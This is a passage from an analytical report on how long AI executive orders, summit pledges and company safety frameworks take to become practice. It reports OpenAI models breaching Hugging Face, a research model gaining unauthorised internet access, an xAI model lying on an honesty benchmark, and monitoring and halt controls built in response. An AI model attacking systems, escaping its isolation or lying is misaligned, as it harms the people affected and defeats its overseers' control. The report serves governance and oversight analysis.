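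The clearinghouse is easier to date. The Treasury had to set it up with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Digital Policy Alert's *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative, implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules* dates the announcement to 14 July, which gives a lag of 42 days and slippage of 12 days. The slippage could be smaller, since officials may have formed the clearinghouse before announcing it.

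The third case matters most for AI safety. Agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline". But *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The White House reviewed the framework with companies the next day and had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

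The order reasonably classified the test for dangerous cyber capabilities, since an outline of how to attack computers shouldn't be public, but it didn't classify the framework. The only evidence that agencies met this deadline is a claim by the office that set it. And because the task was to "design" the framework, agencies could complete it without testing any models.

The Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the September accord, has the next deadline. It has 120 days from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, so its deadline is 12 February 2027. By 6 December, 52 days had passed. It isn't clear what the task force is meant to produce. Stan describes the aim as settling how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and, by the White House's account, discussed no new laws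 or rules. Emil Michael, one of its four leaders, is to build a system for labs to report incidents. A working reporting system by February would be much better evidence of implementation than a set of written recommendations, though either might let the task force declare itself finished.

### Why agencies miss deadlines

Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of capacity, meaning too few technical experts and too little committed leadership. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020. A staff shortage alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Agency workers took on Biden's order on top of their existing jobs. "We didn't take things off their plate," the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said in Axios' *AI executive order hits 6 month mark* (2024). Yet GAO found that all 13 tasks it checked were complete. The tasks missed in March 2026 were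 mostly legal analysis, which requires lawyers more than AI engineers.

Staffing probably matters more when an agency has to run a programme than when it has to write a document. Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists, had brought in just 10 people by late May 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Days later, the June order gave officials 60 days to expand Tech Force's "hiring and placement pathways" for cybersecurity specialists, a deadline they could meet without hiring anyone.

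A president can't appropriate funds by executive order, so agencies often have to pay for new tasks out of existing budgets. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) quoted critics who thought that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had a large share of the technical work, was badly underfunded. NIST still published drafts of two major guides in April 2024, three months before the final versions were due. Tight budgets may have made the work less thorough, but there is little sign that they delayed it.

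Unclear ownership explains more of the early failures. The 2019 order applied to agencies with "regulatory authorities" but didn't list them, so an agency could miss a deadline without knowing it had one. When Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies the order covered, they got no answer. Biden's order assigned its tasks much more precisely, and Lawrence told FedScoop at the time that it had "significantly more specificity" than the earlier texts.

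But naming a responsible office doesn't guarantee that it will meet a deadline. The AI in Government Act had four requirements with deadlines, three of which named a single responsible office, and agencies missed all four. The December 2025 order named the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department, and both missed their deadlines.

A change of priorities accounts for several of these cases. Congress passed the AI in Government Act, and Trump signed the order on trustworthy AI, within weeks of a change of president, so officials may reasonably have doubted that anyone would follow up on either. OMB's guidance is the best single test of this explanation because the office and the job stayed much the same. OMB missed the statutory deadline by more than two years, then issued guidance on the exact day a sitting president's own order required. Agencies' plans fit this pattern too. Stanford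 HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that only 12% of agencies published the plans required under the 2019 order, but 86% filed the compliance plans required in 2024, and it gives leadership much of the credit.

Priorities can also shift within one presidency. In June 2026 an expert told Axios that gaps in federal AI work came from the loss of many skilled staff and the president's changing views. The same Axios newsletter reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced new agreements to test companies' models, then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its order. The final order gave the centre no role.

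A president's signature doesn't guarantee attention, however. Under Trump, OMB's memorandum on regulating AI came about 16 months late, even though he had ordered it himself. Biden's White House convened the agencies and published a list of results when deadlines arrived. That routine probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from those of the clearer wording of Biden's order and the surge of public interest in AI after ChatGPT. The routine also gave officials a reason to call a task complete as early as they plausibly could.

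## How long does a company's safety framework take to become practice?

Anthropic took 20 months after publishing a safety framework to apply its stricter safeguards to a model, and OpenAI took 19. Google DeepMind aimed to finish implementing its framework by early 2025 and reported progress on time, though outsiders can't confirm how much it had done. xAI published an honesty limit in its framework and about a week later released a model that failed it.

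These lags are hard to compare because most promises in a framework are conditional. The company has to act only if a model reaches a stated threshold, so it can keep such a promise for years without doing anything. The companies also rewrote their frameworks, and some rewrites removed promises that no model had yet triggered.

### From capability threshold to decision

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most follow the same four steps:

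1. Capability threshold: the company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic science degree make biological or chemical weapons.
2. Test: staff, sometimes with outside experts, measure whether a model has that ability or is close to it.
3. Required safeguard: the company adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.
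4. Decision: managers judge whether the protections are good enough to keep training the model or to release it.

All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

The decision is usually the vaguest step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), under Google's framework the response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils listed as examples. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear which body at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

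### Two clocks

A conditional commitment has two lags:

lag from publication = date the safeguard is in place − date the company published the promise

lag from the trigger = date the safeguard is in place − date a model reached the threshold

The lag from publication depends partly on how fast AI improves. If no model becomes dangerous for three years, a company can wait three years to activate a safeguard and still keep its commitment. The lag from the trigger, the point when a model reaches the danger threshold, matters more for safety. It should be zero or negative, because the safeguard should be ready by then. Until a model reaches the threshold, a company without the safeguard isn't late.

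A company learns that a model has reached a threshold only when it runs a test. Anthropic originally tested at least every three months, but extended the interval to six months in October 2024. If a model is equally likely to reach the threshold at any point between two tests, the average delay in detecting this is half the interval, so the change raised it from six weeks to three months. The true delay may be shorter, because Anthropic also tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, according to a summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

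Even a finished test may not establish how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

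In practice, the company decides when the second clock starts, and it has a commercial reason to start it late. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, so her article argues one side, though most of its facts are specific and come with dates.

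A dataset can reduce the problem by recording three dates for each trigger: the company's first warning that a model may be near the threshold, its formal finding, and the day the safeguard started working.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 covered models that could help people make weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

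On 15 October 2024 Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning, including software that scans questions and answers in real time, and about 20 security controls. It activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. That was 611 days after it published the policy and 219 days after the plan. Anthropic acted as a precaution, without having confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, so the lag from the trigger was about zero. On the dates alone, this is the best example of a conditional commitment working as intended.

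But Anthropic had changed the standard eight days earlier. Until 14 May, ASL-3 security excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the hardest spies to stop. The new version also excluded other state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders in general. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the main weapons risk comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees stealing it would barely affect that risk. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable a year earlier. Because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the original standard.

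Anthropic has also publicly reported small failures to follow its own policy, which few companies do. In a review of its first year under the policy, it said it had finished one round of tests three days late and, in other tests, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. To address the late tests, it lengthened the interval between rounds, which it said would avoid rushed work.

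Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed on 24 February 2026, 889 days after the first version. It dropped the promise to hold back models, whatever rivals did, until adequate safeguards existed. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals. The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will grade its own progress publicly.

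By 2 April, 37 days later, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Like the dated steps in the White House accord, these were quick to complete. Improving security will take longer, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

### OpenAI

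OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The April 2025 revision set two levels of dangerous capability. "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

The company first applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025, to a product called ChatGPT agent. It had publicly warned a month earlier that its models were approaching the threshold.

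OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity, for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, went less smoothly. OpenAI said the missing safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy. But Gallagher notes that OpenAI had acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and had said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. Both details weaken OpenAI's defence. On its reading, the safeguards depended on a trigger it couldn't reliably measure, so the second clock might never start.

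#### August to November 2026

The Critical level came into use in 2026, soon after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face hack |
| 7 August | It finds that its unreleased Astra model may have Critical cyber capability |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical |
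| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | It publishes early guidelines for safety cases |
| 9 November | It announces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads |
| 18 November | It describes its controls from research to release |

The two-week pause in August affected reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them against attacks, and extend monitoring. Many other Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

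The dates are most useful for monitoring. OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools from 7 August, zero days after the company's own finding. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

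OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "the awkward part". OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. If an outsider had asked in June whether the company monitored its models, it could have truthfully said yes, even though its monitoring didn't cover this one.

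It is unclear whether the framework caused the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) links the pause to the hack, while OpenAI cites both the hack and the evidence about Astra. The framework required safeguards during development once a model was Critical, so it probably influenced which workloads stayed off. But OpenAI would have had strong reasons to stop some training even without a framework, because its models had just attacked another business.

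The lag to release depends on the starting date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The release came 27 days after the finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had been building the safeguards for weeks, so the two-day gap doesn't prove that it rushed. But the gap left outside experts almost no time to examine the case for releasing the first model in the company's highest danger category.

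On 18 August, OpenAI had also said that it was adding controls to isolate risky workloads from the internet. Thirty-three days later it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November frontier training ran without live internet access, and staff could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that account is right, OpenAI took at most 92 days from announcing stronger isolation to cutting the connection, with one known failure during that time.

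Safety cases are at an earlier stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November the company described safety cases as part of its process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A document called a safety case may fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept, so a dataset needs separate rows for the first document given that name and the first one that an outsider finds convincing.

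OpenAI changed much of this practice before it changed the framework. In August it promised to revise the framework to reflect safeguards that staff were already using. An analyst who tracked only new versions of the framework would have missed the monitoring rule or recorded it late.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and said it aimed to have the framework fully implemented by early 2025. A target date is useful and unusual, since most frameworks have none. But it is hard to judge whether Google met it, because "early 2025" could mean January or April, the date was an aim rather than a promise, and Google didn't list what "fully implemented" would include.

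When Google published the second version of the framework in February 2025, it reported that it had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. If that counts as implementation, the lag was under nine months and there was no slippage. But a company can add a step to its process without having every safeguard ready, so the statement is better evidence that the framework was in use than that it was fully implemented, and Google is the only source for either claim.

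A later episode shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a process. The framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, the document that reports a model's tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had it for seven days while Google pointed them to tests of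 its predecessor. This doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, because a company can run evaluations and publish them later. (Google has also been late with a model card before.)

### xAI

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. Gallagher describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders. It promised a revised version within three months, but the fuller text didn't appear until August. Gallagher calls that six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline in February. Measured against the date in xAI's own draft, the slippage was about three months.

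The August text set a rare, easily understood numerical limit. Under it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they appear to believe. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on MASK.

xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. There is something to this, since MASK doesn't measure how well a model writes software. But a coding agent can act for long periods without supervision and then report on what it did, which is a situation where lying is dangerous. xAI had also finished the text only days earlier, and could have written an exception for coding models into it. The critics have the better argument. On their reading, xAI broke the commitment on the day of the release, and on xAI's reading the second clock never started.

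xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the rate of lying, because otherwise the model would have been over the limit. Being a single point under could reflect real improvement, tuning to pass the test, or luck.

The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI's own wording, as quoted by METR, is also loose, setting out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

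### What the revisions removed

Companies have tightened some of their rules. For instance, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The table lists changes that reduced the company's obligations or gave it more discretion.

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | At least every six months |
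| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A set level of autonomy triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Reconsider the thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No further development if risk remains Critical after safeguards | Development may continue with sufficient safeguards |
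| OpenAI, April 2025 | No adjustment for rivals' conduct | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in stated situations involving rivals |
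| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees see them |

OpenAI's change on Critical models is smaller than it looks, because under the 2023 rule, OpenAI scored models with their safeguards in place. A model like Astra might have passed under that rule too, if OpenAI had judged its safeguards strong enough.

The biggest loss is the promise to pause even if rivals do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3.0 replaced this with two narrower promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that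 every such rival can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it.

These promises are also harder to monitor than the old one. Their triggers depend on what rivals are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. They also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic uses for a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It redefined that threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model hasn't crossed the threshold if AI is dramatically speeding up research but something else is slowing it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found that difficult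 to define, but each new definition changes when the second clock starts.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy contained such conditions, not how firmly they bound the company, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in between.

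### Learning, rivals or escape?

The companies give two main reasons for the changes, one of which is that they learned from experience. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chat programs, and some of the original rules became outdated. A fixed list of tests can become useless once every model passes it. Several of the smaller changes in the table, such as the six-month interval, are easy to defend on these grounds.

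The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It also cites the research organisation RAND, which has described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible", so a promise to wait for it could mean stopping indefinitely. AiNews reports that OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals came with a promise to check carefully first. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for slowing development through collective action among labs and government measures that change the labs' incentives.

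Critics reply that a company can never breach a commitment that it revises before the commitment takes effect, and the record gives them good evidence. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. It says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

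Anthropic was always open that it could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), including if its rivals didn't make similar commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

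The competition argument is strongest for long pauses and weak for short ones. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost. OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks in August, paused again for 11 days in the autumn, and released its most capable model in between. So a leading company can evidently stop some work for weeks without losing its position, though nobody has tested a six-month pause. Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as to pause for a fixed few weeks and explain publicly whenever a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. That would have preserved a clear trigger without requiring the company to wait for security that nobody can build.

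The new laws only partly close the gap between announced and implemented measures, because some of the more demanding promises remain voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and a state prosecutor can check that document, but the company can choose which document the duty covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable legal document in May 2026 and said that its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law.

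### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare two published versions of a framework. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by providing a dated changelog and marked-up copies of several revisions. Outsiders can also see when a company releases a model, whether it publishes a promised report on time, and whether the report contains the promised sections.

Outside researchers can test some safeguards directly, for example by trying to get a released model to explain how to make a weapon. Companies pay people to find such weaknesses. Researchers can also rerun public benchmarks. xAI's limit attracted criticism largely because it was a number on a public test, while a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to measure. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since it is easier to catch a company breaking a clear one.

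Outsiders have to take a company's word for nearly everything that happens inside it. They can't see whether thieves could copy the weights, how many training runs the monitors cover, or how managers reached a decision. The evidence for OpenAI's two pauses comes from its own posts. A delayed product might hint at a pause, but OpenAI released Astra between the two, so release dates alone would not have revealed that training had stopped. The 35-second halt is also a company-reported figure, and no independent observer has watched a test to confirm it.

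Anthropic's current policy has partial remedies. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports and can object if the public version is misleading, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, the company will pay an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safer. Outside experts must review a full Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Company officials or its oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. In February 2026 Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review, although it was running trials. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, though the review may be private.

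The review rules are stricter about who may review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and shouldn't depend on its approval for their income or reputation. They see the whole report except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A review on those terms would give an analyst a dated judgement by someone outside the company that a safeguard was working, which the four companies' histories mostly lack.

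## What becomes of safety pledges made to governments and at summits?

Companies often publish the documents they promise to governments, especially when there is a deadline, but outsiders can seldom tell whether they kept their other promises. One study found public evidence for about half of what 16 companies had promised under the 2023 White House commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks within about nine months. Ten had done so by March 2025, and the other six still had no comparable framework that December.

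### The 2023 White House commitments

President Biden's White House collected signatures in three rounds. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight commitments:

1. Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
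3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what their models can and can't do.
7. Research the risks that AI poses to society.
8. Use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight pledges had a deadline. The companies said they would keep to them until regulations covered the same issues. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 didn't cancel them.

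The wording of the commitments is too loose to check directly, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question taken from the text of the pledge. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights. With 16 companies, that made 480 questions.

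They answered these questions using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They gathered each company's main documents, used an AI search tool to find more, and checked its results by hand. Two researchers answered every question separately, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

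The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

| Score | Signed July 2023 | Signed September 2023 | Signed July 2024 |
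|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI | | |
| 80% | Anthropic | | |
| 77% | Google | | |
| 73% | Microsoft | | |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta | | |
| 53% | | IBM | |
| 50% | | Nvidia, Salesforce | |
| 43% | | Cohere | |
| 37% | Inflection | Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | |
| 13% | | | Apple |

The published average is 53.3%, though Wang and colleagues give figures between 52% and 54% elsewhere. The scores in the table average 52.5%. Adobe's score of 37% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the difference between the two averages is exactly four indicators and the published ranking places Adobe between scores of 50% and 43%.

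Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two indicators each, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%, with eight scoring zero.

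All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them market the models. All 16 also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

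Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, and the September group 44.6%. These are nearly the same finding, because the July group consists of the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored only 37%. Signing early doesn't seem to have helped by itself. The Forum's members build some of the most capable models, and the commitments suit companies like that best. For example, a company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few weights to protect. Apple's score is harder to interpret than the rest because Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

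### Why a zero is not a broken promise

A zero means that the researchers found no company document that adequately showed the company had done what the indicator describes. The company may still have done it. The signatories promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A company could guard its model weights very well and still score zero, and it has a good reason not to describe its defences in detail, because the description would help a thief. Companies also delete old pages or make them hard to find on their websites.

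Wang and colleagues still think it fair to judge a public promise by public evidence. They point out that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a score of zero still isn't evidence that a company broke its promise.

A company could get a positive score while doing something that worked against the commitment, because the researchers still gave credit for constructive steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the pledge caused any of the companies' actions.

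The study assessed companies at a single point, 529 days after the first ones signed. For a company that signed in July 2023, a positive score therefore shows only that the lag to published evidence was at most 529 days, and a zero does not show when the company acted, if it did.

The companies' own accounts don't fill the gap very well. While preparing *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), staff at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also asked companies about the White House commitments. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) described how it encrypts customers' data but didn't mention protecting model weights. Google went through the commitments one by one. Under information sharing it listed its signature of the Seoul commitments, and under AI-generated content it listed an accord on election deepfakes. An analyst who accepted those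 entries would be counting one announcement as the implementation of another.

Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims for similar reasons. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who report flaws, but it hadn't said that its reward scheme covered its AI systems.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments named a document and a date, which makes them much easier to track. On 21 May 2024, 16 organisations promised the UK and Republic of Korea governments that they would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so they had 265 days. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company promised not to develop or deploy it.

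Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

| Signatory | Safety framework published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before the pledge |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before the pledge |
| Google | May 2024 | Before the pledge |
| Naver | 2024 | Early |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | At about the deadline |
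| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full text in August 2025 | Draft at the deadline, full text six months later |
| IBM | None, only a summary of its existing AI governance | Disputed |
| Samsung | Framework for AI that runs on its devices | Disputed |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Nothing by December 2025 | At least 294 days late |
| Magic (signed February 2025) | 2024 | Before it signed |
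| Nvidia (signed February 2025) | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| MiniMax, 01.AI (signed February 2025) | Nothing by December 2025 | At least 294 days late |

Some of these dates are approximate. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024, and the web address of Cohere's framework contains "february-2025". The dates for several others, including Magic, Meta and Microsoft, fit their positions in METR's March 2025 list of frameworks, which appears to be chronological. A proper dataset would need exact days, because the deadline fell between 9 and 11 February.

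xAI's draft is a good example of how dates can go wrong. It was ready for the summit, but the copy that METR linked to in March has 20 February in its file name. Someone who took the date from the file would record xAI as ten days late. xAI may simply have replaced the file, which companies can do without telling anyone.

#### Did the pledge cause the frameworks?

Of the ten original signatories that have a framework, three already had one when they made the pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic had published its policy 245 days earlier, so its lag is negative. The summit could therefore have prompted at most seven of the ten frameworks.

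For most of those seven, the timing is fairly strong evidence that the deadline mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by that November and noted that more than half of them had announced theirs in 2025. Six of the original signatories published in the month of the summit. They would have been unlikely to all finish in the same few weeks without a shared deadline, though they may have intended to write a framework anyway, perhaps to prepare for regulation.

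A deadline can also lead a company to publish an unfinished document. xAI's draft outlined thresholds and named benchmarks, but the passage METR quotes describes them only as tools that "could be used".

#### The companies that have published nothing

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) also found no framework from any of the three.

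The Chinese signatories may be doing a good deal of safety testing without having done what they promised in Seoul. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of many public-facing generative models to register them and pass a security assessment before release. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed domestic commitments that included testing before release. But Zhang and colleagues note that the government's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, while the Seoul frameworks were supposed to deal with catastrophes.

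The excuse doesn't apply to Mistral, which is French, or to Inflection, which is American. But Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and a company that has changed that much may have nobody left who feels responsible for a pledge it signed.

### Why the counts disagree

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the commitment. The phrase must mean that each company fell short on at least one component, not that all ten did nothing, because the ten include Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

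| Count | Signatories covered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
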